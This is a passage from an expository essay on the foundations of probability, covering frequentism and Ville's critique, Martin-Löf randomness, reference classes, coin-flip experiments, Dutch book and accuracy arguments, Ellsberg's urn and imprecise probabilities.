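The last column of the table shows a weakness, because the share of heads approaches 1/2 but never falls below it. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that adding more rules does not help. For any countable list of rules, some sequence passes them all even though its share of heads approaches 1/2 from one side only. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) gives a short proof, using a sequence in which the share of heads never exceeds 1/2.

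For a fair coin, the probability that heads never fall behind tails is about 0.08 in 100 tosses, 0.008 in 10,000 and 0.0008 in a million, and it approaches 0 as the number of tosses grows. So von Mises's definition counts some sequences as random even though they have a property whose probability is 0.

Von Mises's conditions also allow some gambling systems to succeed. Suppose heads never fall behind tails, and the list of selection rules includes every rule of the form "keep each toss made when heads are exactly k ahead". If the lead kept returning to some lowest value, the rule for that value would eventually select only heads, which the conditions forbid. So the lead must grow without limit, though it shrinks as a proportion of the number of tosses. Someone who starts with £1 and bets £1 on heads every time always has £1 plus the lead, so they never go broke and their wealth grows without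 limit. The conditions don't rule this out because they restrict only the proportion of heads.

Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales. The gambler may vary the stakes but never bet more than they have. Ville proved that for any property with probability zero, a single strategy makes the gambler's money grow without limit on every sequence with that property. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) credits Ville's work with inspiring Joseph Doob's theory of martingales, which is now central to probability theory.

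Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. Wald was also unmoved, and complained that critics who used to say the definition of a collective excluded too many sequences now said it excluded too few. He also thought that only finitely many rules could matter in any application.

### Martin-Löf's definition

In 1966, the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf proposed the definition of randomness that is now standard. He called a sequence random if it has no property that an algorithm can show to have probability zero. To show this, the algorithm must, given any positive number, list groups of sequences that together include every sequence with the property and have a total probability no greater than that number. There are only countably many algorithms, so almost every sequence is random by this definition.

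For example, the sequences that begin with ten heads have a total probability of 1/1,024, those that begin with twenty have about one in a million, and so on. An algorithm can list these groups, so a sequence containing only heads is not random. Ville's one-sided sequences are not random for the same reason. In about 1970, Claus-Peter Schnorr characterised Martin-Löf's random sequences as those against which no betting strategy of a certain computable kind can win without limit.

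This definition answers Ville, and it is not obviously circular. The tests use probabilities for groups of sequences, but a frequentist can treat these as pure mathematics, like lengths on a line. Each number p has its own set of tests, and a sequence can pass all the tests for at most one value of p. We can call that value the probability of heads. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) is an attempt to rebuild probability theory on this basis. But the definition applies only to infinite sequences.

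### Hájek's objections to the infinite run

Kolmogorov wrote in 1963 that limiting frequencies do nothing to justify applying probability to practical problems, in which the number of trials is always finite. Any finite sequence of results is consistent with any limiting frequency. Even after a million heads in a row, later tosses could bring the limiting frequency of heads to 1/2, or even to 0.

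In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), Hájek objects to the infinite sequence itself. No coin lasts forever, so the definition depends on what would happen if somebody tossed it infinitely often, and it is hard to see what facts could settle that. If the tosses are a matter of chance, they could all land heads, or the share of heads could swing without approaching any limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek writes that in appealing to such imaginary trials "we have left empiricism behind".

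A limit also depends on the order of the results. If a sequence alternates heads and tails, its results can be reordered so that two heads come before each tail. Every toss still appears exactly once, but the share of heads now approaches 2/3 instead of 1/2. Other orders give any limit from 0 to 1. Results can be ordered by place as well as by time, which may seem the natural order. Hájek imagines somebody tossing coins on a train that moves back and forth along a west-east track. Listing the results from west to east could give a different limit from listing them by time.

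The law of large numbers, which many people take as proof that probabilities are long-run frequencies, uses probability in both its assumption and its conclusion. It states that if an outcome has the same probability p in each of a series of independent trials, its frequency will approach p with probability 1. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads lies between 0.47 and 0.53 is about 95 per cent. If we explain this 95 per cent as the frequency of such results in many runs of 1,000 tosses, we can again say only that the frequency will probably be close to 95 per cent.

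Limiting frequencies can also violate countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up even when there is an infinite sequence of them. Suppose a machine prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Each number has a limiting frequency of 0, so these frequencies add up to 0, but the limiting frequency of printing any positive integer at all is 1.

### Replies on behalf of frequencies

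Von Mises took it as a fact of experience that frequencies settle down, and he made this an axiom instead of relying on the law of large numbers. The law then becomes a theorem about what happens when we cut a collective into blocks. If we cut a collective of coin tosses, in which the frequency of heads has limit 1/2, into blocks of 1,000 tosses, the share of heads lies between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 95 per cent of the blocks in the long run. This avoids the circularity, but it assumes what many people hoped the law would explain.

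*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) defends the idealisation of infinite sequences, arguing that physicists routinely use infinity in this way and that many experiments confirm that frequencies settle down. If a stable frequency suddenly moved, scientists would look for a change in the conditions, just as they would if a steady magnetic field jumped from 0.5 to 0.7 tesla. Vervoort's own definition, however, doesn't use infinite sequences. It applies to events that people repeat, or could repeat, in similar conditions, and it gives a probability only to a certain precision, which improves with more trials. The definition also allows irrational probabilities, since fractions can approximate them as closely as we like.

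*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, a reply to Hájek in *Erkenntnis*, treats the infinite limit as an inexact description of long finite runs and argues that Hájek's objections do not count against this use of it. Pruss grants that fourteen of Hájek's fifteen arguments are strong against the standard theory but still defends a version of frequentism that uses infinite sequences.

These replies work well for coins that people toss often, but less well for the coin melted after one toss. In that case, "could repeat" refers to tosses that never happened, so Hájek's question about what makes claims about them true arises again.

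### Single cases and reference classes

In one of von Mises's examples, 940 of 85,020 insured men aged forty died within a year, so the probability of death in that group is about 0.011. But he held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one man, "has no meaning at all for us".

The reason is that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose a hospital's records for an operation look like this:

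| Group of patients | Number | Survivors | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |
| Patients over 70 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Patients over 70 who exercise regularly | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |

A patient aged 75 who exercises belongs to all three groups. A reference class is the group in which we count cases to find a frequency, and the problem of choosing one is the reference class problem. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. But reliability is a matter of degree, and if we keep adding details, we end up with a class that contains only this patient, where the frequency is 0 or 1.

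Von Mises avoids the problem by refusing to give the patient the probability they wanted, which is consistent but unhelpful to the patient. His position also rules out probabilities for scientific theories, since a theory is not one of a long series of trials.

Popper abandoned the frequency view because of an example. A loaded die is thrown many times and shows a six a quarter of the time, but two or three throws somewhere in the middle are made with a fair die. The fair throws belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, but most people would say that each has a 1/6 probability of being a six. A frequentist can answer that they belong to a different collective, the one the fair die would produce. In that case the physical conditions determine which collective a throw belongs to, and Popper concluded that probability is a property of those conditions.

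The problem also arises outside frequentism. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hájek compares it with Carnap's requirement that we use our total evidence, because in both cases we need to know which facts are relevant. On the logical view we do not need to choose between the three groups, since everything we know about the patient goes into the premise. But if we also know that the patient is diabetic and have no figures for diabetics, we need a further principle, such as indifference, to get a number from the premise.

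### Symmetry as a hypothesis

Jaynes holds that symmetry in our information is enough to fix a probability. A frequentist treats the symmetry of a coin or die only as a reason to guess that the frequencies will be equal, and the guess may be wrong. Wolf's dice looked symmetrical, but one of them clearly favoured some faces.

A coin toss could be symmetric between heads and tails, and between landing on the side that started face up and landing on the other side. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued from physics that only the first of these symmetries holds. A tossed coin usually wobbles, so it spends slightly more time in the air with its starting side up. From measurements of real tosses, they predicted that it would land on that side about 51 per cent of the time.

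Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping coins of 44 kinds in runs of about 100. They chose the starting side for the first flip of each run at random or by an algorithm, caught the coin in the hand, and started each later flip from the side that had just landed up.

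| Outcome | Flips | Share | 95 per cent credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same side as at the start | 178,079 | 0.5077 | 0.5060 to 0.5094 |
| Heads | 175,421 | 0.5001 | 0.4985 to 0.5018 |

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, here starting from a uniform prior. The number of heads is well within one standard deviation of half, which is consistent with heads and tails being equally likely. The number of same-side landings is about nine standard deviations above half, which is strong evidence that a coin is more likely to land on the side it started on.

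Individual shares ranged widely, from 0.487 to 0.601, and the bias shrank as people flipped more coins. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the share starts at about 0.515 and that the bias might almost disappear after some 10,000 flips, perhaps because people learn to toss with less wobble, though tiredness could also explain the change. Without the four people with the largest bias, the overall share falls to 0.506. The participants knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, but an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious.

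For a frequentist, "the probability that a coin lands as it started" is less definite than it sounds, because it differs between people and changes over time for the same person. A real series of flips therefore does not behave like a single collective.

### The coin or the toss?

Jaynes argued in *Probability Theory* that a coin has no physical probability of heads, because the frequency depends on how people toss it. Anyone who understands the mechanics can learn to toss a coin so that it spins like a plate and lands the same way up every time. Jaynes threw the lid of a pickle jar in several ways and got very different frequencies.

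The experiment supports him on this point, since knowing who tossed the coin is more useful than knowing which coin it was. The bias varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.016, while the share of heads varied from coin to coin with a standard deviation of only about 0.002.

This counts against treating probability as a property of the coin alone, but not against von Mises, for whom a probability belongs to a series of trials, or Vervoort, who assigns it to the object together with its surroundings. They still disagree with Jaynes about what the probability describes. If we describe a toss in full detail, mechanics determines the result and the probability is 0 or 1, so any other value depends on leaving some details out. Jaynes took this to show that the probability describes our incomplete information. A frequentist answers that leaving out details only selects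 a class of tosses, and that the frequency in that class is a fact whatever anyone knows.

Both descriptions fit the data. On either view, someone who doesn't know the starting side can use a probability of 1/2 for heads, and someone who sees heads facing up can use about 0.508. The views differ over the first toss of an unfamiliar object, where Jaynes may be able to assign a probability but a frequentist can only hypothesize one.

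### Neyman's error rates

In the 1930s the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, proposed judging a statistical method by how often it would lead to mistakes, which avoids asking for the probability of a single hypothesis. They treated an unknown quantity, such as the mass of a planet, as a fixed number with no probability, and assigned a probability of error to the method because scientists can use it repeatedly.

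A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 per cent of its uses. The uses need not be repetitions of one experiment. If a scientist calculates 1,000 such intervals for 1,000 different quantities over a career, about 950 should contain the true value. Neyman thought of the method as a rule of behaviour, and he did not claim that it shows how strongly to believe that any one interval contains the true value.

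An example by James Berger and Robert Wolpert shows how much the two can differ. An instrument measures an unknown whole number, and its reading is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. We take two readings. If they differ, we guess the number between them, and if they agree, we guess the reading minus 1. The guess is right whenever the readings differ, which happens half the time, and whenever both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. The method is therefore right 75 per cent of the time.

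Yet if the readings are 6 and 8, the number must be 7. If both are 8, the number is 7 or 9, and the guess of 7 is right only half the time. Someone who has seen the readings would not describe their confidence as 75 per cent. A frequentist can report separate error rates for readings that agree and readings that differ, as many statisticians would recommend. But this means choosing a reference class, and Neyman's theory gives no general rule for how finely to divide the cases.

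### Probability as a game

Ville's betting strategies suggest another way to connect probabilities with data. Vovk and Shafer (2003) describe it as an approach to the foundations of probability that Kolmogorov did not consider. Vovk and Shafer replace the infinite run of identical trials with a game. Before each event, a forecaster announces a probability, which serves as the price of a bet that pays £1 if the event happens. A sceptic then buys or sells as many of these bets as they like, as long as they cannot lose more than they have. Then everyone sees whether the event happens.

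If the sceptic multiplies their money many times, that is evidence against the forecaster. The account does not assume that the trials are alike, so the forecasts can be for rain today, an election tomorrow and a football match on Sunday. Shafer and Vovk proved a version of the law of large numbers for such games. They showed that the sceptic can bet in a way that never leaves them broke and makes them unlimited money unless the average difference between the forecasts and the results approaches 0.

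The coin flips show how the test works. Suppose a forecaster gives each flip a probability of 1/2 of landing on its starting side. A sceptic who has read Diaconis and his colleagues starts with £1 and bets 2 per cent of their money on the starting side every time. Each win multiplies the money by 1.02 and each loss by 0.98. After 178,079 wins and 172,678 losses, the sceptic would have about £28 quadrillion. The same betting on heads would have left them with far less than a penny.

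This treats single cases better than von Mises did, since each event has its own probability. Unrelated forecasts can be tested as a series, though one forecast still can't be tested alone. The game does not determine which prices the forecaster announces, and these could come from frequencies, symmetry or the forecaster's own opinion. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who always says 0.3 is safe against a sceptic who knows nothing about the weather, but loses heavily to one who looks at the clouds. How good the forecasts are therefore depends on what the sceptic knows.

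## Degrees of belief measured by bets

In Vovk and Shafer's game, a forecaster's prices may express only opinion. Ramsey and de Finetti, independently and within a few years of each other, used such prices to define the strength of an opinion. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If 30p is both the most you would pay for the ticket and the least you would sell it for, your degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

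De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, required a person to be ready to take either side of the bet. Someone who sets a price of 0.30 should be as willing to pay 30 lire for a promise of 100 lire if the event occurs as to accept 30 lire and make that promise. A person who may have to do either has no reason to set the price too high or too low.

Ramsey considered measuring belief by how strongly we feel convinced, but rejected the idea because we feel almost nothing about the things we take for granted. He thought the strength of a belief is how far we would act on it if the occasion arose, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it.

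Ramsey gives the example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could tell him. Suppose that reaching the right town is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and that he loses 1 unit for every 100 yards he walks to ask. If he would walk at most 200 yards, the 2 units he loses by asking must equal his expected loss from not asking, which is 10 units times the probability that he is wrong. That probability is therefore 20 per cent, so he is 80 per cent confident of his road.

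In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, Suppes (2006) agrees that beliefs cause actions but thinks Ramsey was too casual about how we tell a belief from an idle thought. Ramsey had compared belief with electric current, which physicists measured by its effects without knowing what it was. Suppes replies that Maxwell was not satisfied with knowing only the effects.

### Measuring value and belief together

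Money is a poor unit for these measurements. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but people may not bother to think about a small bet. Ramsey therefore needed to measure how much people want things without already knowing how strongly they hold their beliefs.

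Ramsey started with propositions whose truth a person does not care about for its own sake, which he called "ethically neutral". A tossed coin landing heads is usually ethically neutral, but a fan's team winning is not, because the fan values the victory even without a bet.

Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and we offer them a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives them the concert if the coin lands heads and the film if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If they don't mind which bet they get, they believe to degree 1/2 that the coin will land heads.

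We can now use the coin to measure value. Suppose the same person is indifferent between the film for certain and a toss that gives the concert for heads and an evening at home for tails. The film's value must then be halfway between the other two. If we give the evening at home a value of 0 and the concert a value of 1, the film is worth 1/2. If a museum visit lies halfway between the evening at home and the film, it is worth 1/4.

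With values in hand, we can measure any belief. We offer the concert if tomorrow's train is late and the evening at home if it is not. If the person finds this exactly as good as the museum visit, their degree of belief that the train will be late is 1/4. In general, the degree of belief is

(value of the certain prize − value of the worse prize) / (value of the better prize − value of the worse prize).

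The proposition no longer has to be ethically neutral, as long as the value of each prize includes whatever the person gains or loses from the proposition being true or false.

Ramsey listed eight axioms about preferences. For example, if one option is as good as a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is as good as the third. He then showed that degrees of belief defined in this way obey the addition and product rules. He left the mathematics as a sketch because he thought the underlying psychology was only roughly true.

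### Dutch books

Ramsey also remarked that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose beliefs broke these rules. Philosophers now use the term "Dutch book", whose origin is uncertain, for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Suppose you price a £1 ticket on A and a £1 ticket on "not A" at 60p each. Someone can sell you both for £1.20, and exactly one will pay, so you lose 20p whatever happens. If you price each at 40p, they can buy both from you for 80p, and you will have to pay out £1.

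In de Finetti's example, a team can win, draw or lose, and someone sets a price for a bet on each outcome. That person avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to 1. If the prices are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, an opponent can buy a ticket that pays 100 lire on each outcome, spend 90 lire in total and collect 100. If the prices are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can sell the three tickets for 110 lire and pay out 100.

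The same method works for each of the basic rules:

- **No price may be negative.** Someone who prices a ticket at −10p would pay a stranger 10p to take it, and might then have to honour the ticket as well.
- **A certainty must cost £1.** Someone who sells a £1 ticket on a certainty for 90p is bound to lose 10p, and someone who buys it for £1.10 loses the same.
- **Prices must add.** Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and someone prices A at 30p, B at 20p and "A or B" at 60p. An opponent sells them the ticket on "A or B" and buys the other two from them. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the person has lost 10p.

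To derive the product rule, de Finetti used a bet on A that is called off, with the price refunded, if B turns out false. The most you would pay for such a bet with a £1 prize measures your probability of A given B. Suppose you price this bet at 60p, a £1 ticket on B at 50p, and a £1 ticket on "A and B" at 20p, when the product rule requires 30p. An opponent sells you the conditional bet for 60p and buys from you the ticket on "A and B" for 20p and a 60p ticket on "not B" for 30p. These two tickets together pay exactly what the conditional bet pays, so you lose 10p whatever happens.

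This argument needs a converse. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that a bad outcome for everyone who breaks the rules of probability is no reason to obey them if those who obey face the same outcome. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955: no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the rules. By that person's own probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of 0, and so does any finite combination of them. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have an expected gain below 0, so no such combination exists.

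### Changing one's opinion

These bets all take place at one time, so they don't show how to revise an opinion. David Lewis devised a separate argument about revision, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

Suppose you think there is a probability of 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight, and 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow tomorrow. Your probability of rain given a fall is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But you plan to lower your probability of rain to 0.6 if you see the barometer fall. Someone who knows your plan can sell you three tickets this evening at prices you consider fair.

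| Ticket | Price | You get if the barometer stays up | You get if it falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays £1 if the barometer falls and it rains | 40p | 0 | 60p, by selling the ticket |
| Pays 80p if the barometer stays up | 40p | 80p | 0 |
| Pays 20p if the barometer falls | 10p | 0 | 20p |
| Total | 90p | 80p | 80p |

If the barometer falls, the first ticket becomes a simple bet on rain, which you will now sell for 60p. You lose 10p either way. Brian Skyrms proved that people who plan to follow Bayes' theorem are safe from such schemes.

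The argument applies only to someone with a fixed plan. Van Fraassen pointed out that if you have no plan and simply end up with a degree of belief of 0.6, nobody could have known beforehand which tickets to sell you. The argument also requires that the possible observations exclude one another. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that if they overlap, even people who follow Bayes' theorem can face a sure loss.

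The philosopher David Christensen doubts that a sure loss from bets made at different times shows any inconsistency. A husband and wife with different opinions can also be led into a sure joint loss, and neither need be irrational. A defender of the argument can answer that you already have your plan for changing your beliefs, and that it conflicts with the prices you now accept for conditional bets.

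However, van Fraassen used a similar set of bets against anyone who does not trust their own later opinions. Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will make them believe, an hour from now, that they can fly. Trusting that future belief would be absurd, yet not trusting it exposes them to a sure loss. A sure loss from bets made at different times therefore cannot show by itself that someone is unreasonable. Lewis's argument succeeds only as far as we already accept that a plan for revising beliefs should match one's present conditional probabilities.

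### Preference and accuracy

Savage reached the same rules without separate bets on each proposition. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a person's preferences among acts, where an act has a definite result in each possible state of the world. The best known of its seven postulates is the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two acts share in some states should not affect which act a person prefers.

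If you would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow, you find rain more probable. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage needed events that can be divided as finely as we like. For example, ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose you don't mind which sequence your prize depends on. If you prefer betting on rain to betting on 307 of the sequences, but don't prefer it to betting on 308, your probability of rain is about 0.3.

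Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his postulates chooses as if they were maximizing expected value, using one set of probabilities and one scale of value. But the postulates are demanding. One requires a person to be able to compare any two acts, and Keynes would have denied that people always can.

The accuracy argument dispenses with preferences among prizes and asks only how close a forecast comes to the truth. De Finetti used a quadratic score. It counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squares of the forecast's errors, so a lower score is better. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5:

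| Forecast for A and for "not A" | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent forecast is better whether or not A is true. If we plot the probabilities of A and not-A as a point in a square, the coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two possible truths. The score is the squared distance from the forecast to the truth. Moving from an incoherent point to the nearest point on the diagonal brings the forecast closer to both ends. No forecast beats a coherent one in both outcomes.

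In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the result to many other measures of inaccuracy, and argued that coherence follows from the aim of believing what is true. But the result depends on the measure. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true, and we add up the errors without squaring them. A forecast of 1/3 for each scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while an incoherent forecast of 0 for each always scores 1, which is better. Defenders exclude this measure because it would lead someone who finds the three equally probable to prefer a forecast that is not their own. Excluding it seems right, but this reason depends on equal thirds being a reasonable opinion, which is part of what the argument was meant to show.

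### Does a sure loss show a bad belief?

You can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet. Hájek compares the threat of a clever bookmaker with the danger of dying in Venice, which you face only if you go there but which is hardly a reason to stay away. Ramsey thought that we bet all our lives, for instance whenever we go to the station and trust that the train will run. This supports the link between belief and action, but in a bet like this one, no opponent is trying to exploit our inconsistencies.

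Hájek has also pointed out that incoherent prices can guarantee a gain. Someone who prices bets paying £1 on A and on "not A" at 60p each could sell both and make 20p whatever happens. But someone with coherent prices of 50p would also sell both at 60p, since that is better than their fair price, so the possibility of a sure gain is not an advantage of incoherence.

Another difficulty is that the value of one bet can depend on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. They might accept either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but not both. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes the second worse. The argument for additivity assumes that a package of bets is worth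 the sum of what each bet is worth. We can measure the prizes in units of value instead of money, but Hájek notes that such units are usually defined with a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's, which yields the rules of probability without a Dutch book.

Ramsey's remarks suggest a reading that makes the loss less important. He wrote that the choices of a person with incoherent beliefs would depend on the form in which the options came, "which would be absurd". A ticket on A and a ticket on "not A" together always pay £1, so someone who would pay £1.20 for the pair but only £1 for a £1 coin has put two values on the same thing. On this reading, the bookmaker only draws attention to the inconsistency, so it doesn't matter whether anyone ever meets one.

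Degrees of belief can still differ from betting prices. Brian Hedden has argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that equating them assumes part of the conclusion. For example, someone might believe both A and "not A" to degree 0.6. A 60p ticket on A would gain them 40p if A is true and lose them 60p if it is false. They weight both outcomes by 0.6, which gives −12p, so they refuse the ticket. By the same calculation, a ticket on either A or "not A" is worth 50p to them. Their beliefs are incoherent, but their prices are coherent, so nobody can exploit them.

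De Finetti would say that a degree of belief is just a betting price. That makes the two identical by definition, but in some cases they seem to differ. Suppose you know that a long mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, but not which. Any price other than 0 or 1 exposes you to a sure loss, so if you were forced to bet, it might be safest to guess one of them. Yet a belief of 1/2 reflects your evidence better than certainty does.

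In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) tried to show that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves. Being more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to be an intellectual mistake, whatever a person wants. He argued that beliefs sanction certain bets as fair even if nobody places them, and that incoherent beliefs sanction bets that cannot all be fair. The encyclopedia's objection is that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences. This seems correct, and it makes the accuracy argument the better route for anyone who wants to derive the rules from the aims of belief alone.

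Jaynes rejected betting as a foundation for probability. In *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, Velupillai (2015) argues that Jaynes's reasons were aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic, and that they were misguided. Under extended logic, the objection has some force, because fossils support a conclusion about a rock's age to the same degree whether or not anybody wants money, and a robot without desires should be able to reason about them. But Ramsey used bets to measure belief, and they give a clear meaning to a degree of belief of 0.6. Cox's theorem assumes that plausibilities are numbers but doesn't provide a way to measure them.

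### Is any coherent opinion allowed?

Someone who believes with probability 0.99 that the moon is made of green cheese, and with probability 0.01 that it is not, is coherent. Critics take this to show that subjectivism is too permissive.

De Finetti replied that we do not use logic to check our premises either. If Socrates is a tree and trees are snakes, it follows that Socrates is a snake, even though Socrates was in fact a man. In the same way, probability theory allows every coherent set of prices, and the choice among them is a separate question. People may choose by symmetry in games and by frequencies in statistics, and sometimes the reasons are so compelling that everyone with common sense agrees.

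Ramsey also welcomed the separation, because it removed the principle of indifference from formal logic. He asked how logic alone could divide the spectrum into equally probable bands. He did not think all coherent opinions were equally good, but he left comparing them to a "larger logic", the study of how well habits of belief lead to the truth.

This answers the charge that subjectivists must approve of the green-cheese opinion. They can call it foolish but not illogical, which is not enough for Keynes or Jaynes.

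Some subjectivists accept further rules. Abner Shimony proposed that nobody should be certain of anything their evidence does not entail. Paying £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if such a proposition is true can bring a loss but never a gain. The rule conflicts with ordinary updating by Bayes' theorem, which gives probability 1 to whatever we have observed, even though an observation is not a truth of logic.

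Lewis's Principal Principle (1980) has had more influence. It applies to people who think some events have objective chances. If you know that the chance of an event is r, and have no information that bypasses the chance, such as a report of the result, your degree of belief in the event should be r. If you think a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, your degree of belief in heads should be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7.

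The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has constructed a kind of Dutch book for the Principal Principle, which tells you to match your degrees of belief to the chances you know, but it guarantees only an expected loss. If you know that an atom has a 0.2 chance of decaying in the next hour and you pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it decays, you will lose 30p on average, but you may win 50p. Breaking the principle therefore isn't incoherent in the original sense, which requires a certain loss. The principle also leaves people free to disagree about what the chances are, and it had no role in de Finetti's theory, because he thought that probability is always subjective.

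### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's theory implies that ignorance about a probability should not matter in itself. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, described choices that suggest it does. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Possible probability of winning |
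| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, but no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that red is more probable than black. "Red or yellow" is then more probable than "black or yellow", so bet 3 should be better than bet 4. Together, the two preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same in bets 1 and 2, and the same in bets 3 and 4.

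Savage's defenders can treat these choices as mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. Yet many people stick to their choices after someone explains how they conflict with the axioms, and Ellsberg reported that Savage's own choices had violated them. The choices make sense to someone who distinguishes, as Keynes did, between a probability and the weight of the evidence behind it. We know that a third of the balls are red, whereas the probability of 1/3 for black is only a balanced guess.

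### Buying and selling at different prices

De Finetti's method assumes that the most you would pay for a ticket equals the least you would accept for it. Theories of imprecise probability drop this assumption. You might pay up to 20p for a £1 ticket on black and refuse to sell one for less than 50p. The lower price measures how strongly you are committed to black. The upper price shows how strongly you are committed against it, since selling a ticket on black for 50p amounts to buying one on "not black" for 50p. Between the two prices you need not bet, and these theories treat that reluctance as part of the measurement, whereas for de Finetti it is a nuisance.

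The prices must still satisfy rules. For example, your buying prices for A and "not A" must not total more than £1. Someone who judges each of Ellsberg's bets by its lowest possible probability of winning gets 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and so makes the popular choices.

Peter Walley, who developed a detailed theory of this kind in 1991, held that beliefs based on little information should be indeterminate. Joyce agrees that a spread of probabilities is the proper response to unspecific evidence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example that makes the view attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No symmetry or frequency helps us find the probability that the next object is toothpaste, and 0.54 seems as arbitrary as 0.18.

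Elga nevertheless rejects imprecise probabilities, using two bets on a proposition H. In bet A you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. In bet B you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know you will be offered both bets, one right after the other. Taking both guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

With a single probability for H, you never make the mistake of refusing both bets, because bet A is favourable if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4. But if your probability is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is favourable at some points in the range and unfavourable at others. If that makes each bet optional, you may refuse both. You could use the middle of the range, 0.45, but then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and the range was supposed to avoid such precision.

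In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also argues that Elga has not established his case. Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets.

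A less drastic defence is to compare whole plans. Refusing both bets leaves you $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever the probability of H, so you can rule out refusing both before the first offer. The drawback is that your attitude to bet B then depends on what you did about bet A, although your opinion of H has not changed. That seems minor compared with having to invent a precise probability for the bag and then use it for every bet on toothpaste.

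### The infinite lottery

De Finetti thought that the usual mathematics of probability also assumes too much. In a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, someone with no reason to favour any ticket would give each the same probability. That probability can only be 0, yet some ticket is certain to win.

Kolmogorov's theory requires countable additivity, which rules out the opinion that all tickets in a countably infinite lottery are equally likely to win. One distribution it allows gives the first ticket 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, which puts 99.9 per cent of the probability on the first ten. Every countably additive distribution puts at least 99 per cent of the probability on some finite set of tickets, although infinitely many remain. De Finetti thought a rule of consistency should not force anyone to hold such a lopsided opinion, so he required additivity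 only for finitely many alternatives. Savage took the same position.

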